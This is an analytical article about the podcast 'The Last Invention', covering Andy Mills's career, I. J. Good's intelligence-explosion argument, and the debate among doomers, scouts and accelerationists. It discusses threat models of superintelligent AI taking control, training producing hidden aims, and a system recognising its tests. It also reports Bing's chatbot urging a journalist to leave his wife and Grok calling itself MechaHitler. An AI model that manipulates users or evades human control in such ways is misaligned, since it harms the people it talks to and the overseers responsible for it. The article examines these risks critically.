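# Andy Mills and "The Last Invention", a podcast on the race to build artificial general intelligence

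## Andy Mills, Longview and how the podcast was made

*The Last Invention* is an American documentary podcast about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can learn and do almost any mental task a capable person can. It comes from Longview, a media company that Andy Mills founded with the producer Matthew Boll. Mills, an audio journalist who worked at The New York Times from 2016 to 2021, reported the series. Gregory Warner, a former foreign correspondent for the American broadcaster NPR, hosts it. The eight numbered episodes came out in October and November 2025, and five more episodes about AI followed between December 2025 and April 2026.

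The series is partly a history of AI, from Alan Turing's ideas to ChatGPT, and partly a guide to the dispute over existential risk, the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future. Mills and Warner sort the people in that dispute into doomers, who want the most powerful AI stopped by law; accelerationists, who want it soon; and scouts, who want society to prepare for it.

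### Radio, The Daily and Caliphate

Mills came to the Times from public radio, where he was a producer at Radiolab, a programme about science and ideas from the New York station WNYC. WNYC's *Andy Mills appears in the following* lists a 2013 piece for an episode on speed, in which he helped listeners picture how the modern stock market works and how outdated the usual image of it had become. Much of the work in a series about machine learning is similar, because very little of what happens inside an AI system can be heard or seen.

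Mills says he was the first full-time audio producer the Times hired. In his resignation letter, which Fox News' *'Major league failure' by NY Times on Caliphate podcast* quotes, he recalled an audio department that was just an idea, "nurtured in an old closet."

 with foam panels on its walls. The idea soon had a staff and a hit.

That hit was The Daily, the paper's weekday news podcast, and publicity for *The Last Invention* relies on it. Digital Disruption, an interview show on which Mills appeared, billed him as both co-founder and co-creator of The Daily. In the letter, Mills made the slightly more modest claim that he "helped create" the show in 2017 with Lisa Tobin, Theo Balcomb and Michael Barbaro. The journalism institute Poynter (2017), writing when the show was under three months old, reported that Tobin, who led the audio team with Samantha Henig, recruited several producers to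 launch it, including Mills and Balcomb, and that Barbaro hosted. Third Coast's *Andy Mills*, a profile from an audio festival, lists him as a producer and reporter for the show. He was therefore on the founding team, and "co-creator" is fair if at least three other people share the title, but Poynter's account doesn't support "co-founder".

*The Daily* had passed 20 million downloads and streams by mid-April 2017. Mills said in a trade-press interview, *The twists and turns of audio storytelling with Andy Mills*, that the show's team tried several formats before settling on a long look at one story with the reporter closest to it. *The Last Invention* divides the work the same way, with Warner as the host and Mills as the reporter immersed in the story.

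Mills also worked on The Field, with the paper's politics team, and on Rabbit Hole (2020), with the technology journalist Kevin Roose. Of his earlier work, Rabbit Hole is the closest to a series about AI. It followed one viewer's YouTube history and made a case about how recommendation algorithms affect their users.

By his own estimate, Mills's most ambitious project at the paper was Caliphate, a 12-part 2018 series about Islamic State that he made with the reporter Rukmini Callimachi. It won the first Peabody Award for any Times podcast and was a Pulitzer finalist, according to PBS's *'Caliphate' podcast didn't meet standards, The New York Times says* (2020). In December 2020 the Times concluded that the episodes presenting the claims of its central witness, a Canadian named Shehroze Chaudhry, "did not meet our standards for accuracy", as quoted by Columbia Journalism Review. In an NPR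 interview carried by Delaware Public Media, the Times's executive editor, Dean Baquet, said the review had found no attempt by the team to deceive anyone. Mills later wrote that the paper had promised its own fact-checking, but that this system "broke down".

Mills resigned in February 2021, after accusations about his behaviour toward women colleagues at WNYC resurfaced. In his resignation letter, he acknowledged past misconduct but objected to "gross exaggerations and baseless claims" online, according to WUSF's *2 Prominent 'New York Times' Journalists Depart Over Past Behavior* (2021). In a note, Baquet and the managing editor, Joe Kahn, acknowledged his departure and stressed the need for a respectful workplace. In 2022, Mills insisted that he had never committed sexual harassment, according to TheWrap's *NY Times’ ‘Caliphate’ Producer Andy Mills Resigns After Resurfaced Misconduct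 Accusations*.

### From The Free Press to Longview

Mills next made The Witch Trials of J.K. Rowling for The Free Press, a media company founded by the former Times opinion editor Bari Weiss. He then started his own podcast, Reflector, whose first two episodes were about naltrexone, a drug for treating alcoholism, and about drill rap on trial. In *Andy Mills*, an interview for Reason, Mills and the magazine's Nick Gillespie discussed whether there is a market for investigative journalism that serves no partisan cause, and Longview seems to be betting that there is.

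Mills and Boll promised their newsletter readers an announcement in March 2025. The next post in Longview's archive is from 18 September, when they presented the company and *The Last Invention* together.

### Production and release

A trailer had gone out three days earlier, on 15 September 2025. Episodes 1 and 2 followed on 2 October, and Longview's newsletter posts show roughly how the story then unfolded. The 9 October post covered the games and the contrarian scientists behind the rise of modern AI. A week later, the newsletter covered how the people most worried about AI safety came to speed up the race, and on 23 October it covered the first encounters with ChatGPT. The doomers were the subject on 6 November, the scouts on 13 November, and the accelerationists, in episode 8, on 20 November.

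Episodes 7 and 8 of Longview's *The Last Invention* each run a little under an hour, and the notes to both credit seven people with the reporting and production: Mills, Warner, Boll, Andrew Parsons, Megan Phelps-Roper, Seth Temple Andrews and Ethan Mannello. Warner has won a Peabody, covered East Africa as a correspondent and reported for the business programme Marketplace, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *AI's Most Dangerous Truth*. Scott Devendorf and Ben Lanz, who wrote music for the series with Boll and Cobey Bienert, also released a soundtrack album.

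The episode notes name the guests and link to some of their work. The links for episodes 7 and 8 lead to books, personal websites, a podcast, a company and a social media account, but not to any research papers. They let listeners find out more about what a guest thinks but don't give them much help in testing it. The notes for some later episodes are more useful. Those for the episode on AI skeptics link to a paper by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and those for the April 2026 interview link to a criminal complaint.

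Subscribers and sponsors pay for the work. In the closing episodes, Longview thanked Ground News, a service that sells access to news coverage from around the world, and the free-speech group FIRE. Ground News was still a sponsor in February 2026. Neither sponsor depends on AGI arriving soon or on governments stopping it, so these sponsorships give Longview no obvious reason to favour one side of the debate.

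After episode 8 the company kept the feed going with interviews and single reports:

| Date | Episode | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I. | 61 minutes | The Times columnist on what government should do about AI |
| 27 January 2026 | "Build the AI Wall" with Steve Bannon | 52 minutes | Bannon and his technology editor, Joe Allen, make a populist right-wing case for breaking up large technology companies |
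| 20 February 2026 | The AI Skeptics | 75 minutes | Ed Zitron, Gary Marcus and Arvind Narayanan on why they think the AGI race is oversold or wrongly framed |
| 9 April 2026 | Wetwear | 40 minutes | A computer that contains living human neurons; a story first made for Reflector |
| 16 April 2026 | Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words | 20 minutes | An interview with Daniel Moreno-Gama, who faces charges of attempting to kill OpenAI's chief executive |

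None of these titles has a number, but Longview's feed data list the April interview as episode 13. The series therefore has eight episodes according to the titles, or thirteen according to the feed.

Longview then began using the feed for other work. On 20 July 2026 it presented Book Keeper, in which Phelps-Roper, who left the Westboro Baptist Church more than a decade ago, returns to the Bible. Street Fight, a three-part series on homelessness that Emma Pettit reported and Mills helped produce, followed in September. Its last part, from 24 September, was still the newest item in the feed in late November 2026, and Longview had added no AI episodes since April.

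### The title and I. J. Good's argument

Longview's description of the series ends with a race to build "what may be humanity's last invention". The phrase goes back to an argument published in 1965 by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking.

Parts of the argument were older. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), includes a 1951 passage in which Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and said people should expect them to take control at some stage. The timeline also lists a first version of Good's argument from 1959. Good added a mechanism by which machines might surpass people.

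Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would be better at it than any person and could produce a machine better than itself. That successor would be an even better designer and could do the same. Good called this chain an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. People would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, because the machines would do the inventing.

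Good's machine falls between AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI), two terms the series uses. AGI only has to match a capable person across almost all mental tasks, while the series defines ASI as an AI system more capable than all of humanity working together. Good's machine has to outperform every individual person, but not humanity as a whole. Current versions of the argument often require only an AI that can design better AI, even if it is bad at other things. According to these versions, that ability alone would set off a rapid chain of improvements.

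Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That is too strong. A machine may design better than any human engineer and still be unable to design its own superior, since the second task could be much harder than the first. Even if every machine does improve on its predecessor, the gains may shrink. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the next adds half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds two units, however many generations follow:

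1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

If each redesign adds at least as much as the one before, the total grows without limit. Good's premises don't determine which of these patterns would hold, or how long each step would take. The process would be an explosion if each step took a week, but not if each took ten years of experiments and factory building.

Good's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. But in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he also expected the first one to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which was far from obvious at the time. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

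Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge kept that condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), but organism.earth's online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good's* cuts the sentence off just before it.

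The meaning of the title depends on the condition. If the condition holds, people can stop inventing because they no longer have to, but if it fails, the machine may be their last invention because they can no longer make another. Good expected the machine to explain how to control it, but people could rely on that explanation only if the machine were already docile, so they have to solve the main problem before the machine can help. Researchers now call that problem alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what people want of it.

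Good opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Accelerationists could adopt that sentence unchanged, while doomers could base their whole case on the proviso that follows it.

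## The opening tip and the three camps

The series opens with a tip that Mills could not confirm. In "Ready or Not", the first episode from Longview, he tells Warner that a former technology executive contacted him that spring over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The man believed someone was tapping his phone, so Mills went to see him on his next trip to California.

The executive was Mike Brock. The author's note to his *History Will Not Treat Those Sleepwalking Through This Crisis Well* describes him as a former member of the leadership team at Block, the payments company that Jack Dorsey co-founded. He had since started a newsletter. Brock told Mills that a faction in Silicon Valley was plotting to take over the US government. He said the first phase was the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that the Trump administration set up in January 2025. In his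 account, DOGE would fire civil servants and replace them with AI, and in time AI would make all the important decisions in America. Brock called this a "slow-motion, soft coup" and the people behind it accelerationists. He also said he had reason to believe that private investigators had followed him since he published some of this.

### What Mills checked

Mills says he could not confirm some of the claims. For example, Brock said he had briefed the congresswoman Maxine Waters, but she did not respond to Mills's request for an interview. Other claims "started to somewhat fall apart". Then DOGE faltered, Elon Musk left the administration, and the tip seemed to be going nowhere.

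This account of the checking is thin. A meeting with Waters would show only that Brock had repeated his story to a politician. Mills doesn't say which claims failed his checks or what he found when he looked into them. DOGE's decline doesn't show whether the plan was real, since a real plan can also fail. Mills was right to keep the Silicon Valley names off the air, but he broadcast an unconfirmed claim about one senior politician without offering evidence.

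Brock published his own version in *How Silicon Valley’s Corrupted Libertarianism Is Dismantling American Democracy*. He wrote that young technologists inside DOGE were moving government databases to private servers and handing decisions to proprietary AI, while officials who raised legal objections lost their posts. He traced this to the belief that democracy is an obsolete technology, which he says took hold in Silicon Valley after the 2008 financial crisis. Most of the essay is a history of that belief, supported by books, blog posts and magazine reporting. He cites no documents for what was happening inside the agencies and names no AI system. Brock may be right that influential people hold these ideas, but that doesn't establish that anyone was carrying out a joint plan.

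The essay also calls DOGE "the final phase of this plan", but Mills reports it as phase one and doesn't mention the difference. Brock may have meant that it was both the last stage of a long ideological campaign and the first stage of replacing the government.

### From a secret plot to a public ambition

Mills drops most of the tip, but he says one aspect of Brock's story was true and "didn't go quite far enough". Some people in Silicon Valley openly want AI to replace nearly everyone who has a job, in government or out of it. Mills names Bill Gates, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and he plays clips of people promising abundance and cures for all disease. He adds that AGI has been the industry's stated goal for a very long time. Kevin Roose tells him that most of the people closest to the technology would be surprised if AI took more than about three years to beat humans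 at almost all cognitive tasks.

The opening works as storytelling. Listeners who might have switched off during a definition of AGI spend several minutes wondering whether a secret plan is real, then learn that companies have published a more ambitious one. The opening also has a serious point. People tend to discount what companies say about their own products, so they can miss a radical aim that nobody is hiding.

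The opening is weaker as reporting. Brock alleged a seizure of political power, while Mills found companies that want to build and sell a machine able to do any job. Such a machine might lead to a seizure of power, but the companies' plans to build one aren't evidence of Brock's claim. The episode connects the two mostly through the word "accelerationist". Brock's accelerationists are conspirators, and a few minutes later Mills's accelerationists include most of the leaders of the field. Mills does say that they don't see their work as a "shadowy conspiracy", but listeners have already heard the camp's name used as an accusation.

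Some listeners disliked the opening for another reason. One of them, a few minutes into the episode, wrote on the comment page of Blocked and Reported, a podcast about internet controversies, that Brock should not have been giving press interviews at all. Publicity can harm a man who says he is being followed, whether he is right or wrong, but Brock had already published his allegations under his own name, and he chose to sit for the interview.

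Mills comes closest to defending his use of the tip in the episode itself, where he says that "some conspiracies turn out to be true" and that this was also an interesting story. The chance that a conspiracy is true is a good reason to investigate a tip, but only the interest of the story is a reason to broadcast one that didn't hold up. Mills could have opened with the executives' public statements and lost little except suspense. The subject also came up in his publicity interviews. The Fifth Column's *Destroy All Robots…Before They Destroy US* lists "Was DOGE a backdoor to replacing government with AI?" among its topics.

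### Two questions

Tangle, a political newsletter that has collaborated with Longview, described the AI debate as having no clear traditional political dividing lines. Mills therefore sorts people into three camps by whether they think ASI is likely to be catastrophic and whether they think anyone can, or should, stop it.

| | Stop it | Don't stop it, or can't |
|---|---|---|
| **ASI is likely to be catastrophic** | Doomers, who want a legal ban | Scouts, who want society to prepare |
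| **ASI is likely to be a great benefit** | No camp | Accelerationists, who want it soon |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a former accelerationist who has spent years warning about AI, states the doomers' position in episode 1: "if anyone builds it, everyone dies." The scouts also take the danger seriously, but they ask for measures such as open safety testing, whistleblower protection and plans for job losses.

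In *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, Warner recalls that Mills was asking serious people how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction, and that nobody's answer was near zero. Two people could both say 10 per cent and still be in different camps, because one thinks the benefits justify that risk and the other doesn't.

The question about stopping ASI also conflates whether it can be stopped with whether it should be. A scout who would welcome a ban but thinks no government could enforce it differs from the doomers only on politics, while one who thinks AGI would be worth having if people took enough care disagrees with them about the goal. The scouts of episode 7, the game theorist Liv Boeree and the philosopher William MacAskill, look for a "narrow path" between limitless potential and irreversible loss, which sounds closer to the second view.

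None of the three camps includes people who oppose AI because they expect it to stay firmly under its owners' control. Brock, whose tip opens the series, is one of them. His essay is about who would own the systems that run the government, and he shows no fear that the systems would escape human control.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton is another awkward case, because the series puts him with the scouts although his warning sounds like a doomer's. He left Google in 2023 and began warning that people will develop an AI much smarter than themselves and that "it will just take over". The following year he won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

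Hinton's remarks in a later episode from Longview help explain the choice. He says the only realistic way to coexist with something much more intelligent is "for it to be the mother and us to be the baby". He is proposing a way to live with ASI, whereas the doomers want to prevent it. But humans would not be in control under this arrangement, however well the ASI looked after them. If existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control, Hinton's hopeful outcome is close to what the doomers are trying to avoid. He fits among the scouts because of what he thinks people should do, since his forecast would suit either camp.

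### How fear fed the race

The hardest cases are the people who warned about AGI and then raced to build it. *Speedrun* (2025), the podcast's fourth episode, tells their story from 2012, when the investor Peter Thiel set up a meeting between Musk and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind. As Thiel tells it, Musk described his plan to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth, and Hassabis replied that his AI could follow Musk there. Musk invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. When Google moved to acquire the company, he tried and failed to buy it himself.

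He then began warning about AI in public. He met President Obama and came away thinking nothing would happen. In 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, and after an uncomfortable silence they asked him about orders for Tesla's Model 3. He also held dinners where technology leaders discussed how to stop Google from making a dangerous AI.

Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, was a guest at one of them. He had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger, and he proposed that they build a safe AGI before Google built an unsafe one. Musk agreed to pay for it, and by the end of 2015 they had founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory.

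The partnership broke down after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. Musk complained that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Altman wanted a for-profit arm that could raise money for computing power, and Musk insisted on controlling it. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, reminded Musk in an email that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and said that creating a structure in which Musk could become a dictator was a bad idea. Musk left in 2018. Within months he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI worried him less than before, mostly because he had become fatalistic about it.

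Dario Amodei led on safety at OpenAI but also pushed hardest for larger neural networks. He believed that the networks would become more intelligent if researchers simply made them bigger and trained them on more data. Once OpenAI had access to Microsoft's supercomputers, he proposed using 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training, when a few dozen were a lot for a rich university. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually.

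Roose and the technology writer Jasmine Sun explain his reasoning. He thought researchers couldn't study the dangers of very powerful systems without one to test. He also thought society would adopt whichever model worked best, so the safest model also had to be the best. And he expected somebody to build such a system anyway, perhaps an authoritarian government, so careful people should build one first. In late 2020 Amodei left with several members of the safety team and founded a rival, Anthropic.

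Two years later a rumour spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. OpenAI had meant to wait for its next model, GPT-4, but instead it put a chat interface on the weaker GPT-3.5 and released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first weekend. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT soon had more than a million users.

Everyone in this story could say that somebody else was going to build AGI, and every new laboratory made that more likely. Most of their rivals had the same worries they did. OpenAI set out to beat Hassabis, whom one guest lists among those who said they were most concerned about AI. It later hurried to beat its own former safety staff.

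Fear doesn't explain all of it, though. According to the episode, OpenAI's executives rushed ChatGPT out because they didn't want to look like copycats in a market where they expected the winner to take most of the rewards. Musk's wish to be chief executive is also hard to explain by concern for safety alone. Much of the story is second-hand. The guests include four journalists, and Musk and Altman appear only in old recordings. Amodei had not accepted Mills's request for an interview, and Roose thinks the real reasons for Amodei's departure are more complicated than the official ones.

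Judged by the two questions, Musk, Altman and Amodei all count as scouts, because they thought AGI could be catastrophic and that nobody was going to stop it. Yet episode 1 lists Altman as an accelerationist, and in *The Last Invention* Warner describes Musk as "going from Doomer to Accelerationist". The three men differ from Boeree and MacAskill on a question the scheme leaves out, which is whether to build AGI yourself if nobody will stop it. Chloe Walker notes in her Podcast Review piece, *The Last Invention Concludes with Blind Optimism on AI*, that many of the industry's pioneers began in one group and moved to the opposing one, though some of them may have changed their conduct more than their beliefs.

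### People with no camp

Both of Mills's questions assume that ASI is coming. Another commenter at Blocked and Reported, who works in a field close to AI, complained nine minutes into the episode that doomers and accelerationists are "essentially on the same side" because both believe the hype. A guest in *Speedrun* similarly says that in OpenAI's early days the two groups were "two sides of the same coin", a small band of believers in a field that mostly thought AGI was a fantasy.

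Longview gave the doubters an episode in February 2026 and split them into three groups: those who think the AI boom is a con, those who think language models can't reach AGI without new ideas, and those who expect powerful AI to spread only as fast as institutions can absorb it. These groups don't form a fourth camp, because doubt about when or how AGI will arrive is compatible with almost any view of what it would do. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end, for example, can still dread what a better method will produce and want it banned.

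### Who chose the names

Some accelerationists use that name for themselves. Guillaume Verdon, a guest in episode 8 who posts online as "Beff Jezos", helped start a movement called effective accelerationism. "Doomer" is older internet slang for someone who expects society to collapse, and many of the people Mills calls doomers reject it. Their objection is reasonable, because the word suggests gloom and resignation. Nate Soares and Connor Leahy, who make the doomer case in episode 6, are campaigning to stop ASI, and they would have little reason to do so if they thought disaster was certain.

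Mills coined the name "scout" himself, and it is by far the kindest of the three. A scout goes ahead of the group and comes back with useful information. Longview used that image in its newsletter, where "AI scouts search for the narrow path between abundance and disaster". Of the other two camps, one has a name it can be proud of, and the other has a name many of its members dislike.

This tilts the scheme slightly. The name makes a disputed position sound sensible, and so does the arrangement of the camps, which seems to put the scouts between two extremes. Podcast Review calls them the middle ground and suggests that the series should have ended with them. But they aren't in the middle on the danger itself. Sam Harris, whom Mills counts as a scout, introduced episode 1 to his own podcast audience by saying that people out of touch with the worried side are "fairly crazy and doctrinaire".

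Longview gave the doomers a full episode to make their case and the accelerationists the last word, so the running order doesn't favour the scouts. But Longview also says that understanding why people disagree is often more valuable than picking sides, and plainer names would have served that aim better. If the scouts and doomers had been called "preparers" and "banners", listeners would have seen straight away that they disagree mainly about whether a ban is possible or wise.

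## What the guests argue, and how it stands now

In *The AI Doomers* (2025), the sixth episode of The Last Invention, Warner traces both the doomers and the accelerationists to the Extropians, a circle of libertarian futurists that began in the 1980s. Extropy was their word for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of physical systems to fall into disorder. On their email list they discussed Mars colonies, freezing the dead until medicine could revive them, and a superintelligence that would solve every other problem. Members included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research; Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind; and Nick Bostrom.

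Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager and posted in the middle of the night so his parents wouldn't find out. By his early twenties he was running a research group called the Singularity Institute and telling technology companies that no human project mattered more than building AI. He later concluded that nobody would be able to control it. Listeners hear him in episode 1 and in recordings of old talks in episode 6, but Longview doesn't list him among the interviewees, so two of his allies argue his case.

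### The case for a ban

The allies are Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that beats the best human at every mental task.
2. Developers grow such systems by training and don't understand what comes out.
3. A system grown this way will probably pursue things that nobody asked for.
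4. If it is far more capable than people, it will get its way and they won't.
5. Governments should therefore make it illegal to build ASI until somebody knows how to make it safe.

The claim that developers don't understand what they grow has the best support. Engineers understand how training adjusts billions of numbers inside a neural network to improve its answers, but they can explain very little about what the resulting numbers do. Soares's example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Soon after xAI tried to make it less "woke", Grok was calling itself MechaHitler, with some goading from users. Kevin Roose tells a similar story in The Last Invention's *Contact* (2025). In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, told him that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and nobody at Microsoft could tell him why when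 he asked.

Soares illustrates the claim about unwanted aims with a parable from the book. Two aliens watch early humans, whom evolution has in effect trained to pass on their genes. One alien predicts that clever humans will care about nothing else. If so, they should one day compete fiercely for places at sperm banks, but instead they invented birth control and junk food. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness during training, such as a certain kind of response from users.

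The best reply is that evolution is a poor model of an AI company. Developers can, if imperfectly, look inside their systems, test them in made-up situations and correct a bad tendency before it spreads, none of which evolution could do with early humans. Soares and Leahy would answer that results from tests on weak systems may not hold for a system clever enough to recognise the tests. That is a good reason for caution, but the parable shows only that training can produce unwanted aims. It doesn't support the claim in the episode that everyone's death is the most likely outcome.

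In one version of the ending in episode 6, companies and politicians hand more and more decisions to AI because it helps them beat their rivals. Events become harder to understand, and one day people notice that they are no longer in charge. This could happen even if no system had unwanted aims and each did exactly what its owner asked.

The episode also compares ASI to a bridge that its own engineers give a 2 to 25 per cent chance of collapsing. Musk has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10 to 20 per cent. A bridge engineer would base an estimate on load calculations and a long record of other bridges, whereas the figures for AI are guesses. Still, uncertainty about the risk of collapse would not justify opening a bridge.

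The usual objection to a ban is that China would carry on. Soares and Leahy reply that AI companies obey the law, that the Chinese government could shut down its own developers if it wanted to, and that getting both countries to agree is a disarmament problem like the one the United States faced with the Soviet Union. Their ban would not cover self-driving cars, medical research or today's ChatGPT. The case made in the episode also calls for the United States to track AI chips and prepare to sabotage ASI projects.

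Episode 1 includes a remark about attacking data centres. Yudkowsky's 2023 essay for Time magazine is more specific. In it he called for an international moratorium on large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre from the air. He wanted governments to enforce a treaty and was not calling for private attacks. He accepted that this could start a war between nations, which he thought less frightening than letting someone break the moratorium.

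### The narrow path

In The Last Invention's *The Scouts* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls inviting AI researchers and their critics to Puerto Rico in January 2015. His invitation paired a picture of a man digging his car out of the snow with one of the hotel beach. The two groups had mostly thought each other crazy or reckless. After three days of talks, with no reporters present, Elon Musk promised $10 million for research on AI safety.

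Many of those who attended the Puerto Rico meeting later signed the Asilomar principles, one of which asked developers to cooperate so that nobody would cut corners on safety. The episode conflates the two meetings, but the principles came out of the second, held in California in 2017. Tegmark finds it "very depressing" to see how some of the principles have aged.

William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, argues against simply stopping. He says superintelligence could cure diseases and make everyone rich, so never building it would also be a catastrophe, and each year of delay means deaths that better medicine might have prevented. He puts deaths worldwide at about 100 million a year. The real figure is nearer 60 million, which weakens his point only slightly. But the same technology could also kill everyone or give one country control of the world. The scouts conclude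 that people should build it, but only after the preparations needed to make it safe. In episode 1, Sam Harris calls this route a tightrope.

MacAskill also describes a danger that a ban's supporters rarely stress. He thinks democracy spread partly because ordinary people's work was useful, which gave them bargaining power. If AI does all the work, they lose that power. Human soldiers can also refuse to carry out a coup, but a robot army trained to be loyal to one man would obey him. Solving alignment would not prevent this, since the army would be doing what its owner wanted.

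Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, explains why nobody slows down. Each competitor gives up something it values because it expects the others to do the same, and all of them end up worse off. She calls this trap Moloch, after the god to whom parents in the biblical story sacrificed their children for power and wealth. She says some leaders at AI laboratories would like to test their products for longer but fear losing their engineers to whoever releases first. She proposes diplomacy modeled on the nuclear arms cuts at the end of the Cold War.

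The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Inspectors could count missiles, and no company was making money from them. A government could count large data centres too, but finding out what they are training is much harder, and every country wants the profits from AI. Even Boeree would want the United States to win the race if there were no other option, and a Chinese scout could reason the same way about China.

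Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI is based on how quickly it can share knowledge. Two people can share what they know only by talking, at a few bits a second, while copies of one AI model can exchange billions of bits, so what one copy learns they all learn. He expects such systems to surpass people and doesn't think anyone will stop their development, so he calls for mandatory safety testing and protection for whistleblowers. He also thinks rival states could share alignment research, since no government wants AI to take power from it. But a method for making AI obedient also makes it a better product or weapon, and a country that is ahead may not want to give that away.

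One of Hinton's requests is now law in California. SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 report by The Paypers. Required testing has made less progress, because a company that publishes a framework still chooses its own tests. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Three proposals in Congress would set up federal evaluations, but none had become law by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

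Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award in computing with Hinton, speaks frankly about changing his mind. He says he had read early papers on the danger and ignored them, because people want to feel good about their work. After ChatGPT came out, he began to think about what his grandchild would live through. He now campaigns for regulation and a moratorium on releasing new models, which puts him closer to the doomers than Hinton is.

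Bengio is also working on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would read experiments and propose explanations but have no goals and take no actions. Asked on The Last Invention why companies build AI that acts for itself, he answers, "Because you can make a lot of money." That is also the strongest objection to Scientist AI, since even if it were perfectly safe, companies could keep racing to build the more profitable AI unless governments restricted it.

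### The case for speed

The episode *The Accelerationists* (2025) opens at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Olivier Oullier, a neuroscientist, fits Mills with a headset that reads brain waves, and introduces a friend, paralysed from the neck down, who has used one to drive a racing car. He makes no argument about AGI. Other guests show an insect-sized drone that could check on tomato plants, and describe a pill that might reverse ageing. These are attractive uses of AI, but none obviously needs ASI, so Soares and Leahy could welcome them all.

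Some people who want to build artificial general intelligence quickly don't share the laboratory heads' fear of a careless rival. Investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen think the dangers are overblown. Alex Williams, a socialist British academic, wants machines to take over dull and dangerous work as soon as possible, because people are doing it now.

The most careful argument comes from Reid Hoffman, who founded LinkedIn, invested early in OpenAI and dislikes being called an accelerationist. He says that humanity already faces several existential risks, including nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids and climate change, and that superintelligence would add one more but could also help with the others. He expects the total risk to fall, so he wants to go ahead with building it.

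Whether the total falls depends on the numbers, and Hoffman gives none. Let *a* be the chance that ASI causes a catastrophe and *b* the chance that anything else does. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is:

total = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the other dangers add up to a 10 per cent risk over a century and that ASI would halve that risk.

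| Invented case | ASI's own risk (*a*) | Other risks (*b*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build ASI | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Build a fairly safe ASI | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Build a dangerous ASI | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Build now, at moderate risk | 5% | 5% | 9.8% |
| Wait ten years, then build a safer one | 2% | 5.5% | 7.4% |

On these assumptions, Hoffman is right only if ASI's own risk is below about 5.3 per cent. Even if ASI removed every other danger, its own risk would have to be below 10 per cent, so his argument fails if Musk's estimate is correct. Hoffman calls Hinton's much higher estimate "completely incorrect".

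The last two rows matter more. Building at once is slightly better than never building, but waiting ten years is better still, because research makes ASI safer in that time and the other risks rise only a little. Hoffman's argument can therefore be a good reason to reject a permanent ban and still support delay, and Soares and Leahy don't ask for a permanent ban. The table leaves out the lives that earlier medical progress would save, and those lives are MacAskill's reason for not waiting too long.

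Hoffman argues that delay wouldn't work. People have never all agreed to stop anything important, he says, and if worried people slow down, careless people will take the lead. This is a strong argument against asking laboratories to hold back voluntarily, but a much weaker one against a law that binds them all, which is what the doomers want. It still raises the question of whether countries would sign up.

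Hoffman and Soares both cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Hoffman recalls that some of its scientists feared the bomb would break the Earth's crust, and takes this to show that brilliant people can be wrong. The fear they are known to have checked was that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Soares points out that they settled the question by calculation. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for ASI yet, so neither man can show that his estimate of the risk is right.

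Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the AI hardware company Extropic, thinks that beliefs about the future help to bring it about, and that frightened people give up their freedom to institutions that promise safety. He says this makes housing, education and medicine too expensive. He therefore wants to spread optimism and let markets steer AI. But fear can also be useful. Soares says humanity avoided nuclear war because people saw the danger and backed off.

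Verdon's view on control is surprisingly close to the doomers'. He compares AI to an economy, which a central bank can influence through interest rates but can't direct, and says he doesn't think people will "have control forever over these systems". But he trusts markets to keep AI useful. Markets discipline companies because companies need customers and workers, but MacAskill worries that after AGI most people would have nothing left to sell.

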